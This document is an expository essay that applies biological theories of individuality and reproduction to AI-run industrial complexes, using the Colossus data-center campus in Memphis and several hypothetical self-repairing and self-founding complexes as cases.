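# Biological Individuality and AI-Run Industrial Complexes

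## What counts as an individual in biology

In biology, an individual is a unit that counts as one thing, such as a horse or a single bacterium. Most animals are easy to count, but plants, fungi, corals and insect colonies are not. Over the past two centuries, biologists and philosophers have developed many tests for deciding whether a collection of living parts is one individual, a partnership between several, or only a crowd. Those tests could also be used to assess whether an AI-run industrial complex would be one individual, a partnership, or neither. Such a complex would consist of a group of data centers, the chip factories (fabs) and other suppliers that equip them, and the power plants that supply their electricity, with AI systems making most of the operating decisions.

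Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Individuals*, discusses a familiar living example of each answer. A human being is a collection of cells and clearly one organism. Some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The two cooperate, but they reproduce separately, and every new pairing has to form anew. A school of fish is only a group of separate fish.

*The Problem of Biological Individuality* (Clarke 2010) distinguishes defining "life" from defining "a life". The second task takes life for granted and looks for what separates a living individual from a mere part or group. Similarly, one can ask whether an AI-run industrial complex has the unity of an individual without first settling whether it is alive.

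### The counting problem

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, covers some 43 hectares. Aspens spread by roots that send up new trunks, and the whole grove probably began as a single plant, perhaps 80,000 years ago. Dupré (2026), in *Ellen Clarke's The Units of Life*, gives reasons for and against counting the grove as one individual. In favor, it is genetically fairly uniform and arose from one continuous process of growth. Against, many of the connecting roots have probably decayed, so some trees, or clumps of trees, are no longer physically connected to the rest.

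The botanist John Harper gave the two candidate units separate names in 1977. A ramet is what looks like a single plant, in this case one tree. A genet is the whole genetic individual, in this case everything that grew from the original aspen. Pando has a great many ramets and, on the usual view, one genet. Anyone counting the plants in the grove still has to choose which unit to count, because a new trunk might be an offspring of the old plant or just more of it.

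Lichens are hard to count for another reason. A lichen is a fungus living in close association with algae or cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria). Wilson and Barker (2007) show in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Biological Individuals* that the count can be one (the lichen), two (the fungus and its partner) or three (both of those and the lichen), depending on what the person counting wants to know. It can also be much higher, because the partner is a population of millions of cells.

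An industrial complex could raise both difficulties. If a data center's operator builds a second hall next door and then a third in another state, it is not obvious where growth stops and a new complex begins. A chip factory and a power station do different jobs, and they might be parts of one larger whole, like the fungus and alga in a lichen, or they might be two businesses with a contract.

### Why the count matters

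One response is to let people count individuals however they like. Clarke's main argument against this concerns fitness, which is roughly how many offspring an individual leaves compared with others of its kind. As Olson (2021) puts it, an animal spreads its genes, in the evolutionary sense, by producing more animals, not by adding cells that contain those genes. So anyone measuring fitness must already know which events are reproduction and which are growth.

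*The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke 2013) describes a case where the choice of what to count as an individual changes the prediction. Female aphids produce copies of themselves without sex all summer, then reproduce sexually once at the end of the season. Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the aphids descended from one fertilized egg are a single scattered individual, so their multiplication over the summer is growth rather than reproduction. Other biologists count each aphid as an individual because each develops from its own single cell.

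Suppose every insect in the clone starts the summer with gene variant A1, and one acquires a mutation, A2, that makes it breed faster. By autumn, 80 percent of the clone carries A2 and the rest carry A1. A biologist who treats each insect as an individual would see this as natural selection. If she instead treated the whole clone as one individual, she would see only growth, assume the clone hadn't changed genetically, and predict that next year's clones will mostly carry A1. That prediction would probably be wrong, because most of the possible parents carry A2. Real aphid clones undergo this kind of selection.

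Clarke thinks biologists cannot count genes without identifying individuals, because nobody can directly observe how many copies of a gene a lump of living matter contains. Researchers have to take samples, and to do that properly they must avoid sampling the same individual twice and know how long a generation lasts. With trees that live for centuries, two samples taken a few decades apart could miss evolution altogether.

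Not everyone accepts that evolutionary theory needs individuals this much. Bourrat, in *Biological Individuality*, points out that the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, applies to any collection whose members vary, whether or not biologists would call them individuals. Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, goes further, arguing that a thing can play an important part in natural selection without being an individual in any significant sense. These are good reasons not to assume that selection must act on clearly bounded objects. But in the aphid example, someone still has to choose which unit to count, and that choice affects the forecast.

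### Individuals, organisms and Darwinian individuals

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from three overlapping terms. *Biological individual* is the widest. It covers any unit that biology counts as one thing, for any of several purposes, and Wilson and Barker use it this way, so that some parts of organisms and some groups of organisms qualify too. (Clarke uses "individual" and "organism" interchangeably, which is worth remembering when comparing authors.)

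An *organism* is a unit whose diverse parts work together to keep the whole going, using energy and materials from outside. Some authors also require that it reproduce, but Godfrey-Smith holds that an organism is essentially something that persists, and that it could in principle last indefinitely without reproducing.

A *Darwinian individual* is a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on traits, so that natural selection can act on them.

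A horse is all three, but something can be a Darwinian individual without being an organism, and perhaps the reverse. Genes are Darwinian individuals because cells copy them and the copies form lines of descent, but a gene does nothing to maintain itself and is not an organism. The reverse case is more contentious. Wilson and Barker report Godfrey-Smith's example of the Hawaiian bobtail squid and the *Vibrio* bacteria living inside it, which together may form one organism even though the squid and bacteria have separate lines of descent and the combination has no line of its own. An industrial system could likewise repair itself without making others like itself, so whether it is an organism and whether it is a Darwinian individual need separate answers.

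The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, writing in 1970. Three conditions must hold in a population:

1. **Variation.** Its members differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. **Differences in reproduction.** Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. **Heredity.** Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

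All three have to hold at once. If large animals have more offspring than small ones but the offspring are of random size, the next generation will be no larger on average than the last.

Nothing in the list mentions genes. Clarke's 2013 paper stresses this, again with aphids, which carry different strains of the bacterium *Buchnera*. The strains affect how many young an aphid produces and are passed faithfully from mother to young, so selection can act even among genetically identical aphids. Godfrey-Smith applies the same test to groups, species, artifacts and ideas. In such cases it is often hard to work out what would count as reproduction. Once that is settled, it is a matter of fact whether the conditions hold and whether the resulting selection is strong enough to shape anything or is trivial.

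### How new individuals arise

Several times in the history of life, units that used to live and reproduce separately have become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Many-celled bodies arose this way. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality, and they distinguish two kinds by whether the units that joined were related.

In a *fraternal* transition, the units are kin. The standard example is the many-celled organism, which arose when a cell divided and its daughter cells stayed attached. This happened more than once. Many of the resulting lineages remained thin filaments in the sea, but others led to animals.

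In an *egalitarian* transition, the units are unrelated. Perhaps 1.5 billion years ago, one cell swallowed another, and the swallowed cell's descendants include the mitochondria that now supply energy in animal and plant cells.

Kin share most of their genes, so they have little to compete over. Unrelated partners can bring different abilities, but they also have separate interests that something has to align. For mitochondria, according to Clarke's 2010 survey, it helped that they could no longer move between cells and that offspring inherit them from only one parent, which keeps the mitochondria within a cell closely related and so limits competition among them.

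Either way the parts lose some of their evolutionary independence, and Godfrey-Smith calls them "de-Darwinized". The cells in a human body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, but an advantage that one cell gains over its neighbors has little lasting effect unless that cell belongs to the line that produces eggs or sperm. Biologists can therefore study human evolution without counting muscle cells, even though the parts of each cell may work together very well.

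An AI-run complex could have both similar and dissimilar parts. Copies of one AI model are somewhat like kin, while a chip fab and a power plant are about as different as any two partners in biology.

### The criteria in circulation

Researchers don't agree even on how many criteria there are for biological individuality. Lidgard and Nyhart surveyed two hundred years of literature for a 2017 collection and found 23, according to Wilson and Barker. Bourrat, reviewing the collection, puts the number at 24. Clarke listed 13 in 2010 and "at least fifteen" candidate definitions in 2013.

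The two additions to Clarke's list are metabolic autonomy and functional integration (roughly, parts working together as a whole). In the 2010 survey, Clarke had set aside both, in their general forms, as too vague to settle cases. Omitting integration was bold, since it is close to the criterion that Lidgard and Nyhart found most often in the literature, but it was reasonable because almost everything is organized in some sense. A racing pit crew coordinates closely for a common purpose, but no biologist wants to count it as an individual. Close coordination is also ordinary in industry, so it is fairly weak evidence that a fab or power grid is an individual.

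The criteria also give conflicting results. Clarke tested several living things against six of them: sexual origin, a bottleneck (a narrow stage in the life cycle, such as a single cell), a division between reproductive and other parts, clear spatial boundaries, immune rejection of outsiders, and adaptations of the whole. A puppy passed all six. The aspen grove failed one and was undetermined on the other five, partly because nobody can tell by looking whether a grove grew from one seed, many seeds, or roots that spread from elsewhere. A lobster's claw, which almost no one would call an individual, passed two. The Portuguese man o'war, a floating relative of the jellyfish, passed five and was undetermined on the sixth, although most of the literature calls it a colony. Clarke admits that these verdicts are rough and that readers may dispute any of them.

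Okasha (2022), in *On the very idea of biological individuality*, suspects that the question of what counts as a biological individual is itself flawed. As usually posed, it treats "biological individual" as a sortal, a noun like "horse" that comes with its own rule for counting, and Okasha argues that it is not one. If Okasha is right, it is safer to ask narrower questions separately, such as whether an AI-run industrial complex is an organism and whether it is a Darwinian individual. Whether one criterion should outrank the others is also disputed.

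Some of the criteria, such as development from an egg, have no obvious industrial counterpart. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke argues that biologists should define individuals by what certain mechanisms do, such as suppressing competition among the parts, and not by the particular structures that do it. Similarly, insects, mollusks and owls all have eyes, though their eyes are built very differently. Clarke's argument concerns organisms, but it gives a reason to adapt the criteria by looking for the same effects in a complex, even where the biological structures are missing.

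The first step is to describe the complex's parts, who or what runs them, and what passes between them. The next is to examine reproduction, because studying a population requires some way to tell a new complex from a larger old one. Signs of reproduction include a bottleneck and a germ/soma divide, in which only some parts can give rise to a new whole. Lewontin's conditions, which concern differences between complexes, come next. They are followed by tests of cooperation and conflict among the parts of a single complex, which the biologists Queller and Strassmann combine under the name organismality. The complex can then be compared with living cases: the insect colony, obligate symbiosis (in which at least one partner cannot live without the other) and the holobiont, a host together with all its microbes. Deciding whether people are parts of the complex or outsiders who deal with it depends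 on most of these results, as does deciding what to conclude if the tests disagree.

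## Describing the industrial complex to be judged

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers, most of which contain chips specialized for the arithmetic behind AI models. The computers train new models and run finished ones for users. Nearly all the electricity they draw ends up as heat, so the center also needs a lot of cooling equipment.

A chip factory prints circuit patterns, layer upon layer, onto discs of silicon called wafers. Other plants cut the wafers into chips and package them with memory. A power plant turns gas, uranium, wind or sunlight into electricity for the data center and the chip factory.

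The data center supports the other two mostly by bringing in money. Customers pay for computing, and the operator spends much of that money on chips and power. A data center can also run the software that engineers use to design the next chips, or the control programs for a factory or a grid. This support is less obvious because neither of the other two runs on the data center's output the way a data center runs on electricity.

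### What to write down first

Anyone who wants to apply biological tests to such a complex should first record five things about it:

1. The parts, including buildings, machines, software and the people who work there.
2. Who owns each part.
3. Who or what controls each part, meaning who decides what it does from day to day.
4. What flows between the parts, such as electricity, chips, data, instructions and money.
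5. How long each part lasts, and what replaces it.

Without this record, it is easy to assume the answer in the description. Someone who calls a campus's power station its "heart" or a "vendor" has already partly decided whether the campus is an organism.

### The Colossus campus in Memphis

The Colossus campus, on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, makes a good example because it has generated much of its own electricity. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built it, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, lists four properties in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2*. Two are data centers in Memphis, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The other two are a former warehouse and a power station in Southaven, Mississippi.

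The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and company documents. According to its *Colossus 1* (2026), the computers at that site can draw 340 megawatts (MW). Its *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 946 MW for the larger site in August 2026, up from 239 MW the previous October, and projects 1,531 MW for early 2027. These figures exclude electricity for cooling.

The power supply has changed even faster. In mid-May 2026 Colossus 2 had no electricity from a utility. It ran on about 59 temporary gas turbines at the Southaven plant, which Cleanview put at roughly 1,300 MW. By July there were 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 MW (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*), enough for more than 1.4 million homes. The campus also had a very large battery store. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis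 data center* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July.

Then, in late November, SpaceX connected the campus to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a publicly owned utility. Musk said the link would add almost 1,000 MW, but according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had given no figure, and its last documented approval was for something above 100 MW. The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*, from December 2, reports that SpaceX expected to cut the turbines to 21 that week and 12 by the end of the year. Twelve turbines of average size would supply about 310 MW. Unless SpaceX has also added permanent turbines, running all the computers in Colossus 2 would then take more than 600 MW from the grid, which is closer to Musk's figure than to TVA's last approval.

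The company that owns the computers is often not the one using them. SpaceX owns the chips at both sites, but since May 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has rented all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. At Colossus 2, Anthropic shares the machines with the coding-tool company Cursor and with SpaceX's own AI division, which trains the competing Grok models there. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

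The parts also last for very different lengths of time. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, lists four major versions of Grok between November 2023 and April 2026. Mississippi exempts the temporary turbines from air permits for up to a year. Chips usually last some years, and SpaceX cites an industry estimate that processors and other critical computing equipment make up about 70 percent of the capital cost of AI computing. The buildings, perhaps the part of the site that has least to do with AI, can outlast all of these. Colossus 1 is in a former Electrolux appliance factory, and Cardoso Llach (2025) observes in *The Mississippi Colossus* that the new industry occupies the shell of an old one.

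### What AI runs and what people run

A lot of industrial equipment runs unattended, but much of that automation is older than today's AI models. In a modern chip factory, scheduling software assigns each batch of wafers to its next machine, and overhead carriers take it there. Grid operators use optimization programs to choose which power stations should run. These programs solve problems that engineers have specified in detail, and few people would say the programs are in charge of the factory or the grid.

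AI does run some equipment directly. In 2018 Google announced that a system from its DeepMind laboratory was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centers, and that human operators could take back control. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs. AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It had also suggested a simpler version of a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, which Google adopted after checking that it still worked correctly. These useful improvements each affect only one part of an operation that people designed and supervise.

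The most autonomous system that SpaceX describes in its prospectus is its Starlink satellite network, which made more than 1,000 automated maneuvers a day in 2025 to avoid collisions. SpaceX also hopes to start putting AI computers in orbit as early as 2028, and it does not expect to repair their processors. It would test the chips heavily before launch, and software would move work away from any that failed. This would avoid the need for maintenance robots, but the system would not repair itself as an organism does.

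SpaceX and Tesla are developing Macrohard, a set of AI agents meant to do office work, including entire business processes. If it works as intended, it could take over much of management. But people and human institutions have made the big decisions about Colossus so far. Musk's team brought in mobile generators because utilities had told it to expect to wait years. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and environmental lawyers appealed the next month. AI may well have helped with the planning and paperwork, but none of these steps needed an AI in charge.

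People also still do most of the hands-on work, including building the halls, replacing failed servers and servicing the turbines. SpaceX lists robotics among the trends reducing the need for scarce specialized labor, which is a much weaker claim than saying robots have replaced that labor. For now, people run Colossus with a lot of automation and some help from AI.

### Where the campus ends

Whoever judges a complex still has to decide which of the listed parts belong to it. When counting, Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and contain specialized AI hardware. The buildings do not have to be networked together. Epoch lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as two data centers, while Cleanview profiles a single campus that includes the power station.

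A rule like Epoch's is fine for a census, but there are at least three other ways to draw the boundary when judging individuality, and they enclose different things at Memphis.

An edge drawn by *ownership* includes everything SpaceX owns. That covers the chips in Colossus 1, which only Anthropic uses, but not the rented turbines. (Cleanview names Solaris Energy Infrastructure as the main rental company, with about 1,140 MW committed.) It also includes far too much, because SpaceX owns rockets, a social network and about 9,600 satellites. And ownership can change when nothing physical does. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines and related equipment. Any that were already running at Southaven would have become part of the complex through the sale alone.

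If we draw the edge by *control*, it depends on who decides what each part does. The rented turbines are probably inside. The NAACP and two environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026, accusing it of running the turbines without permits, so the plaintiffs, at least, think xAI was in control. The computers are harder to place because SpaceX keeps the electricity on and the halls cool, but Anthropic chooses which programs to run on its share. Epoch AI (2026) cautions that operators can partition a single facility among several users. If control means choosing the programs, Colossus 1 belongs more with the other data centers Anthropic uses, wherever they are, than with the halls across town.

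If the edge is drawn by *dependence*, it includes whatever the campus needs to keep running. When the NAACP asked a court in May 2026 to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, which put the Southaven plant inside the edge. Six months later, SpaceX had connected the campus to the grid and was preparing to remove most of the turbines, so TVA's network now belongs inside the edge more clearly than the plant does. The edge moved even though the halls had the same owner throughout.

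Dependence has no obvious stopping point. The gas comes from wells, the chips come from factories that rely on other factories, and everything relies on people. A horse depends on grass, but nobody counts the grass as part of the horse. So dependence needs some further condition to mark out an individual, such as that the parts depend on each other.

| | Does SpaceX own it? | Does SpaceX control it? | Does Colossus 2 depend on it? |
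|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 halls and cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colossus 1 chips | Yes | Partly; Anthropic chooses the programs | No |
| Rented turbines | No | Probably | Yes in May 2026, less since the grid link |
| TVA grid | No | No | Not in May 2026, but now yes |
| Outside chip factories | No | No | Yes, for new and replacement chips |
| Rockets and satellites | Yes | Yes | No |

Which of these edges to use depends on the question. Control seems the natural edge for asking whether the parts work together, and dependence for asking what keeps the whole going. Ownership matters most for working out who gains when one part does well at another's expense. Anyone running a test should state their chosen edge beforehand, then check whether a different edge would change the result.

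### The data center as an organism

A simpler approach is to ask only whether a data center looks alive. The fullest attempt at this is *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026), which argues that a data center is often the body of an AI. Some of the paper is playful (it gives the data center a Latin genus name), but its comparison of data centers to living things is detailed.

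Korecki and Carissimo liken a data center's many similar computing units to cells, which combine into larger specialized structures like organs. The outer wall separates inside from outside and controls access, as a cell membrane or skin does. The cooling system holds the interior between 18 and 27°C, with humidity between 40 and 60 percent, while conditions outside vary. They compare this with homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Components wear out, and staff replace them one by one, much as a body replaces old cells. Eventually none of the original parts may be left, which raises the old puzzle of whether it is still the same data center.

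They also say the analogy is limited, because an antelope's "software" runs only on an antelope, whereas any data center can in principle run any program. This is the "many-body problem" of their title. In Memphis, for example, Anthropic's models now run in halls that xAI built for its own models.

A data center also differs from an animal in what its computing is for. An animal's nervous system works toward the animal's survival and reproduction, but most of what a data center computes contributes to its upkeep only indirectly, by earning money. They write that "its price is its life." They add that a data center has no desires of its own, only traces of human ones in its data, and that for now it cannot reproduce without people.

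Korecki and Carissimo conclude that a data center may well be treated as a form of artificial life, but they leave open how far an organism differs from a mechanism. They argue that the market can price the work of both regardless.

The resemblances are real, but things that are not organisms can easily have them too. A household refrigerator has an insulated wall, uses outside energy to hold a steady temperature, and keeps working after a repairer replaces its parts, yet no one thinks it is an organism. Some of the resemblances are also weaker than they first appear. A body makes its own new cells, but a data center's new chips come from someone else's factory. SpaceX also says that data centers on the ground are hard to refit for new generations of chips, so adding capacity usually means building new ones, which is not much like replacing cells.

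A bigger problem is that resemblance doesn't determine what to count as one individual. Korecki and Carissimo compare the data center to a cell, an organ and an organism, but an organ is normally only part of an individual. They also suggest that all the world's data centers, being in constant digital contact, might be a single planet-wide entity. If the same likenesses can support counting one individual per building or one for the whole planet, they don't settle how many there are. So it makes more sense to follow Clarke and ask what a feature does. A wall, for example, would be better evidence of individuality if it also limited competition among the parts inside it.

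### Four versions of the complex

Colossus is too mixed a case to show what each test responds to. It helps to have several versions of an industrial complex that differ in known ways:

1. *Today's supply chain.* Separately owned firms run the data centers, chip factories and power plants. People make the decisions, with AI assistance.
2. *The trading complex.* The plants still have separate owners, but a different AI system runs each one. The plants trade chips, electricity and computing under contract.
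3. *The single-plan complex.* Copies of one AI model run all the plants under one plan. The complex repairs and enlarges itself, but founds no separate complexes.
4. *The founding complex.* This is like the single-plan complex, except that it also starts separate new complexes. Each one begins from a small package containing model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), designs and some equipment. The peculiarities of the old complex are passed on to the new one.

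Only today's supply chain exists, and Colossus is part of it. The trading, single-plan and founding complexes are hypothetical, and describing them is not a prediction that anyone will build one. Their features are stipulated. Robots cannot yet repair a chip factory, for example, which is a good reason to doubt that a single-plan complex will exist soon, but it has no bearing on whether one would be an individual.

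An unusual layout of cooling pipes would be an example of the "peculiarities" in the founding complex. If the designs in a complex's package include that layout, the complexes it founds will tend to have it too, and so will the complexes they found. In the single-plan complex, the layout might spread to every new hall, but all of those halls would belong to one complex.

The definitions do not specify what role people play. The owners of a trading complex could be ordinary shareholders, and a single-plan complex could still employ technicians, as long as AI makes most of the operating decisions. The definitions also do not require the parts to be close together.

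SpaceX's plans are a step toward putting all the main kinds of plant under related owners. With Tesla and Intel, it wants to build Terafab, a chip factory that aims to eventually make a terawatt (a million megawatts) of computing hardware each year. As of the 2026 prospectus, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no specific projects or timelines, and SpaceX expected to keep buying a significant portion of its hardware from other companies. Even a finished Terafab would not make Colossus a single-plan complex, because common ownership would not put the chip factory, data centers and turbines under the control of one AI model.

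## Telling reproduction from growth

Memphis used to have one Colossus data center and now has two. These could be two complexes, or one that has grown. Biologists face the same question when an aspen's roots send up another trunk, and they have some fairly detailed ways of answering it.

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from an analysis close to common sense. Reproduction has three requirements:

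1. A new individual comes into existence.
2. One or more specific earlier individuals are the main cause of it.
3. The earlier individuals are of the same kind as the new one, in a broad sense of "kind".

Growth fails the first requirement because it only adds to an existing individual. Something new that has no definite parents fails the second. Waste and artifacts fail the third. A bird makes a nest, for example, but the nest is not a bird. Like Lewontin's conditions, these requirements could apply to things that are not biological.

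By this analysis, Colossus 2 is probably not the offspring of Colossus 1, because xAI and its contractors and suppliers were the main cause of the new site. They could presumably have built it in much the same way if someone else had owned Colossus 1.

The third requirement allows offspring to look different from their parent. A leafy fern releases spores, and each spore grows into a separate plant, usually small, flat and heart-shaped, whose own offspring are leafy again. Similarly, a new complex could begin as a solar farm with a workshop, looking nothing like its parent, and still count as offspring if it eventually built its own chip factories and data centers.

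### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducing things into three types, mostly by where the machinery of reproduction is.

A *simple* reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains the machinery that copies it. It needs only energy and raw materials from outside.

A *collective* reproducer has parts that can also reproduce, largely with their own resources. Human beings, for example, have children and are made of cells that divide. The inhabitants of a city also have children, but the city's population does not reproduce as a unit. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* attributes this difference to history. Over many generations, a body's cells have lost the ability to live and reproduce alone, so what they do now serves the reproduction of the whole body.

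A *scaffolded* reproducer depends on machinery outside itself. A virus has to enter a cell, which then makes new viruses, and a gene needs a cell to copy it.

Model weights are clearly scaffolded reproducers, since computers copy them. A data center would be one too if a construction company built it from an older center's plans. The founding complex is harder to place. If its own machines prepare the package, and the machines in the package do the building, then the machinery of reproduction is internal. Since chips and turbines don't have offspring, the complex would then resemble a very large bacterium. It would be a collective reproducer only if some of its parts could also reproduce, for example if each campus could build another largely by itself.

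Godfrey-Smith devised the three marks described below for collective reproducers and doubts that they help with other types of reproducer. The scores for industrial complexes therefore treat campuses as the parts and assume that a campus can build another campus. Without that assumption, the germ/soma score would mean little, but a bottleneck would still help distinguish a new complex from an extension of the old one.

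### The three marks

The first mark of collective reproduction is a *bottleneck*. A human life cycle narrows to a single cell, from which the whole body then develops. This gives an intuitive starting point for a new individual. It also affects evolution, because a small mutation in that first cell can alter the entire body, while a mutation in one cell of an adult's liver can't.

The second is a *germ/soma divide*. In mammals, only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can give rise to a new animal. A skin cell can make more skin cells, but it can't naturally make a new human.

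The third is *integration*, or how much the parts depend on each other and divide the work. It often accompanies a germ/soma split, but not always, so Godfrey-Smith scores it separately.

Each mark gets 0, ½ or 1. The scores below put Godfrey-Smith's comparisons of the living cases into numbers, and some could reasonably be half a point higher or lower.

| | Bottleneck | Germ/soma divide | Integration |
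|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak growing from an acorn | 1 | 0 or ½ | 1 |
| Aspen sending up a trunk | ½ | 0 or ½ | 1 |
| Slime mold | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Buffalo herd that splits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oak scores lower because every branch can produce its own pollen and acorns. The aspen is similar, except that a new trunk starts from a piece of root, which is narrower than a tree but much wider than one cell.

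A slime mold forms when amoebas that normally live alone in the soil run short of food. Up to hundreds of thousands of them gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and grows into a stalked structure. Only some of the cells then disperse as spores, so there is some reproductive specialization, but the slug forms by aggregation, so there is no bottleneck. When a buffalo herd grows and splits, by contrast, it's hard to see any reproduction beyond that of the individual buffalo.

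Something with a low score may still be reproducing. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2016) argue that Godfrey-Smith's account is too restrictive, citing biofilms, which are communities of bacteria that grow together on a surface. Biofilms form by aggregation, have no bottleneck and have little reproductive division of labor, yet they go through repeatable life cycles and have adaptations at the level of the whole film. A trading complex that formed anew from plants of mixed origin would raise the same difficulty. But Ereshefsky and Pedroso leave open whether later biofilms inherit anything from earlier ones, so the case against the marks is incomplete.

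### Scoring the single-plan complex

Suppose the single-plan complex has five campuses and builds a sixth. The model that runs the complex chooses the site, sends the designs, and supplies chips from the existing factories. The sixth campus then joins the same plan.

The bottleneck score is 0 because the complex as a whole never narrowed. The new campus may well have started from a small set of files, but the other five kept running, and the sixth became part of the existing complex.

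The complex scores 0 for germ/soma divide, even if one group of its machines specializes in designing and building campuses. Those machines would be more like the growing tip of a branch than a germ line, because they would add to the existing complex rather than give rise to a new one.

The provisional value for *integration* is 1. The plants do different jobs under one plan, and each needs what the others make. The value is provisional because close coordination is weak evidence on its own, and the parts could still turn out to be in conflict.

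The high integration score can't make up for the two zeros. The marks help to decide how clear a case of reproduction is, and here there is no new complex. The single-plan complex can still be an organism in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because an organism needn't reproduce.

Outsiders could change the number of complexes. If a court ordered the owner to sell three of the six campuses, one complex might become two. That would be closer to the buffalo herd than to human birth, because each half would consist of fully grown parts, with whatever differences they already had, and neither would have developed from a fresh start.

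### Scoring the founding complex

The founding complex's package has three parts, and each is a candidate for the bottleneck.

The weights are the narrowest candidate, since a single copy is enough. A change to them could affect every operating decision in the new complex. But weights can't build anything without a computer to run on, and they may not contain the layout of a chip factory in usable detail.

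The design files come closest to fitting the evolutionary reason for caring about bottlenecks. If someone alters the drawing of one valve, every hall in the new complex that uses the drawing will have the altered valve.

The *starter plant* is the equipment that does the first building, perhaps a power source, some machine tools and enough computers to run the model. It widens the bottleneck by an amount that depends on what the old complex sends. The new complex would have to build nearly everything if it received a few machine tools, but much less if it received a finished chip factory, which would also bring its existing quirks.

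It makes most sense to treat the whole package as the bottleneck, since none of its three parts could found a complex alone. The package is small by definition, so the score is 1. The score would drop to ½ if the old complex shipped large finished plants. It should also drop if the old complex kept sending updated weights that overwrote those of the new complex, because later traits would then come from outside the package.

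Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, note that an organism starts as a whole and develops outward, whereas people have so far made robots, factories and bicycles by producing the parts elsewhere and putting them together. A founding complex would be an exception if the new complex grew from its package, but not if the package were just the first of several thousand deliveries.

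The germ/soma score depends on which parts of the founding complex can start a new one, and the definition leaves this open. If any campus can assemble and send a package, the complex is like an oak, on which any branch can flower, and scores 0 or ½. If only one launch yard can do it, the score is 1. Keeping a copy of the weights in every data center doesn't change the score, because a data center may hold the weights without being able to start a new complex, just as a skin cell carries the genome but can't produce a child.

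A launch yard would also filter what the new complexes receive. Suppose the machines at one campus reroute a cooling pipe and never record the change. The yard sends out the official drawings, so no new complex gets the rerouted pipe unless a person or machine adds it to them.

The mathematician John von Neumann saw in the 1940s that a machine could get around this. As Sayama and Nehaniv explain, he described two ways for a machine to make another like itself. It can follow a stored description and then copy the description into the new machine, roughly as cells do with DNA. Or it can examine its own structure and copy what it finds. A founding complex that surveyed itself before sending each package would pass on the rerouted pipe, along with any mistakes. The copying step is essential to the first method, because if a complex used its designs to build another but never handed them over,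 its offspring would be unable to build their own.

The founding complex therefore scores 1 for its bottleneck, anything from 0 to 1 for its germ/soma divide, and 1 for integration, with the same reservation as before. It has the same scores as a human being if it has a launch yard, and is closer to an oak if it doesn't. It is a much clearer case of reproduction than a slime mold, though this result depends on how we stipulated the case.

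Von Neumann also required that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations. Sayama and Nehaniv use "self-replication" for making exact copies and "self-reproduction" for cases where heritable variation is possible. The founding complex counts as self-reproducing because it passes on its peculiarities. If a complex checked every package against a master copy and corrected every difference in what was built, it would only be self-replicating.

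### A second campus: offspring or another trunk?

Real cases would probably fall between these two versions. For example, a complex in Texas might send a package to Norway, where the new campus builds its own power station and data halls but keeps getting its chips from Texas.

Neither distance nor a physical connection is enough to tell reproduction from growth. A complex with a single plan can have campuses on several continents, and two separate complexes could be neighbors. Godfrey-Smith notes that plants grown from runners can stay attached while exchanging very little and hardly depending on each other. Similarly, a data cable between Texas and Norway might carry the whole plan of work or only occasional invoices.

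It is better to consider how the Norwegian campus began and what would happen to it if Texas closed. It began from a package, which counts in favor of calling it offspring. But it can't replace its own chips, so it would wear out within some years of the closure, and it couldn't found a full complex of its own. For now it is more like a trunk on the old root. If it later built a chip factory, it would become a separate complex, even if no one moved it or cut the cable.

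There may be no exact date when this happens, and evolution doesn't require one. Godfrey-Smith argues, for example, that strawberry plants on runners can evolve if they meet Lewontin's three conditions, even if someone doubts that each plant is a new individual. If this is only "a reproduction-like process", he writes, then such processes are enough. An investigator could count the Norwegian campus as a partial case and check whether the results change when it is left out.

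### Janzen's objection: one scattered complex

All the complexes founded from one set of weights might be a single individual. That would follow from Janzen's argument about aphids and dandelions, under which copying would never count as reproduction.

The reasoning works by small steps. An oak's branches share a trunk, and everyone counts the oak as one plant. An aspen grove's stems are connected underground, but the count shouldn't depend on whether people can see the connection. Violets spread by thin runners that often break, yet they grow in much the same way. Many dandelions make seeds without sex, so the seeds are genetic copies of the parent. Janzen treats these seeds as parts of one plant that happen to move around, and calls the whole scattered dandelion "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

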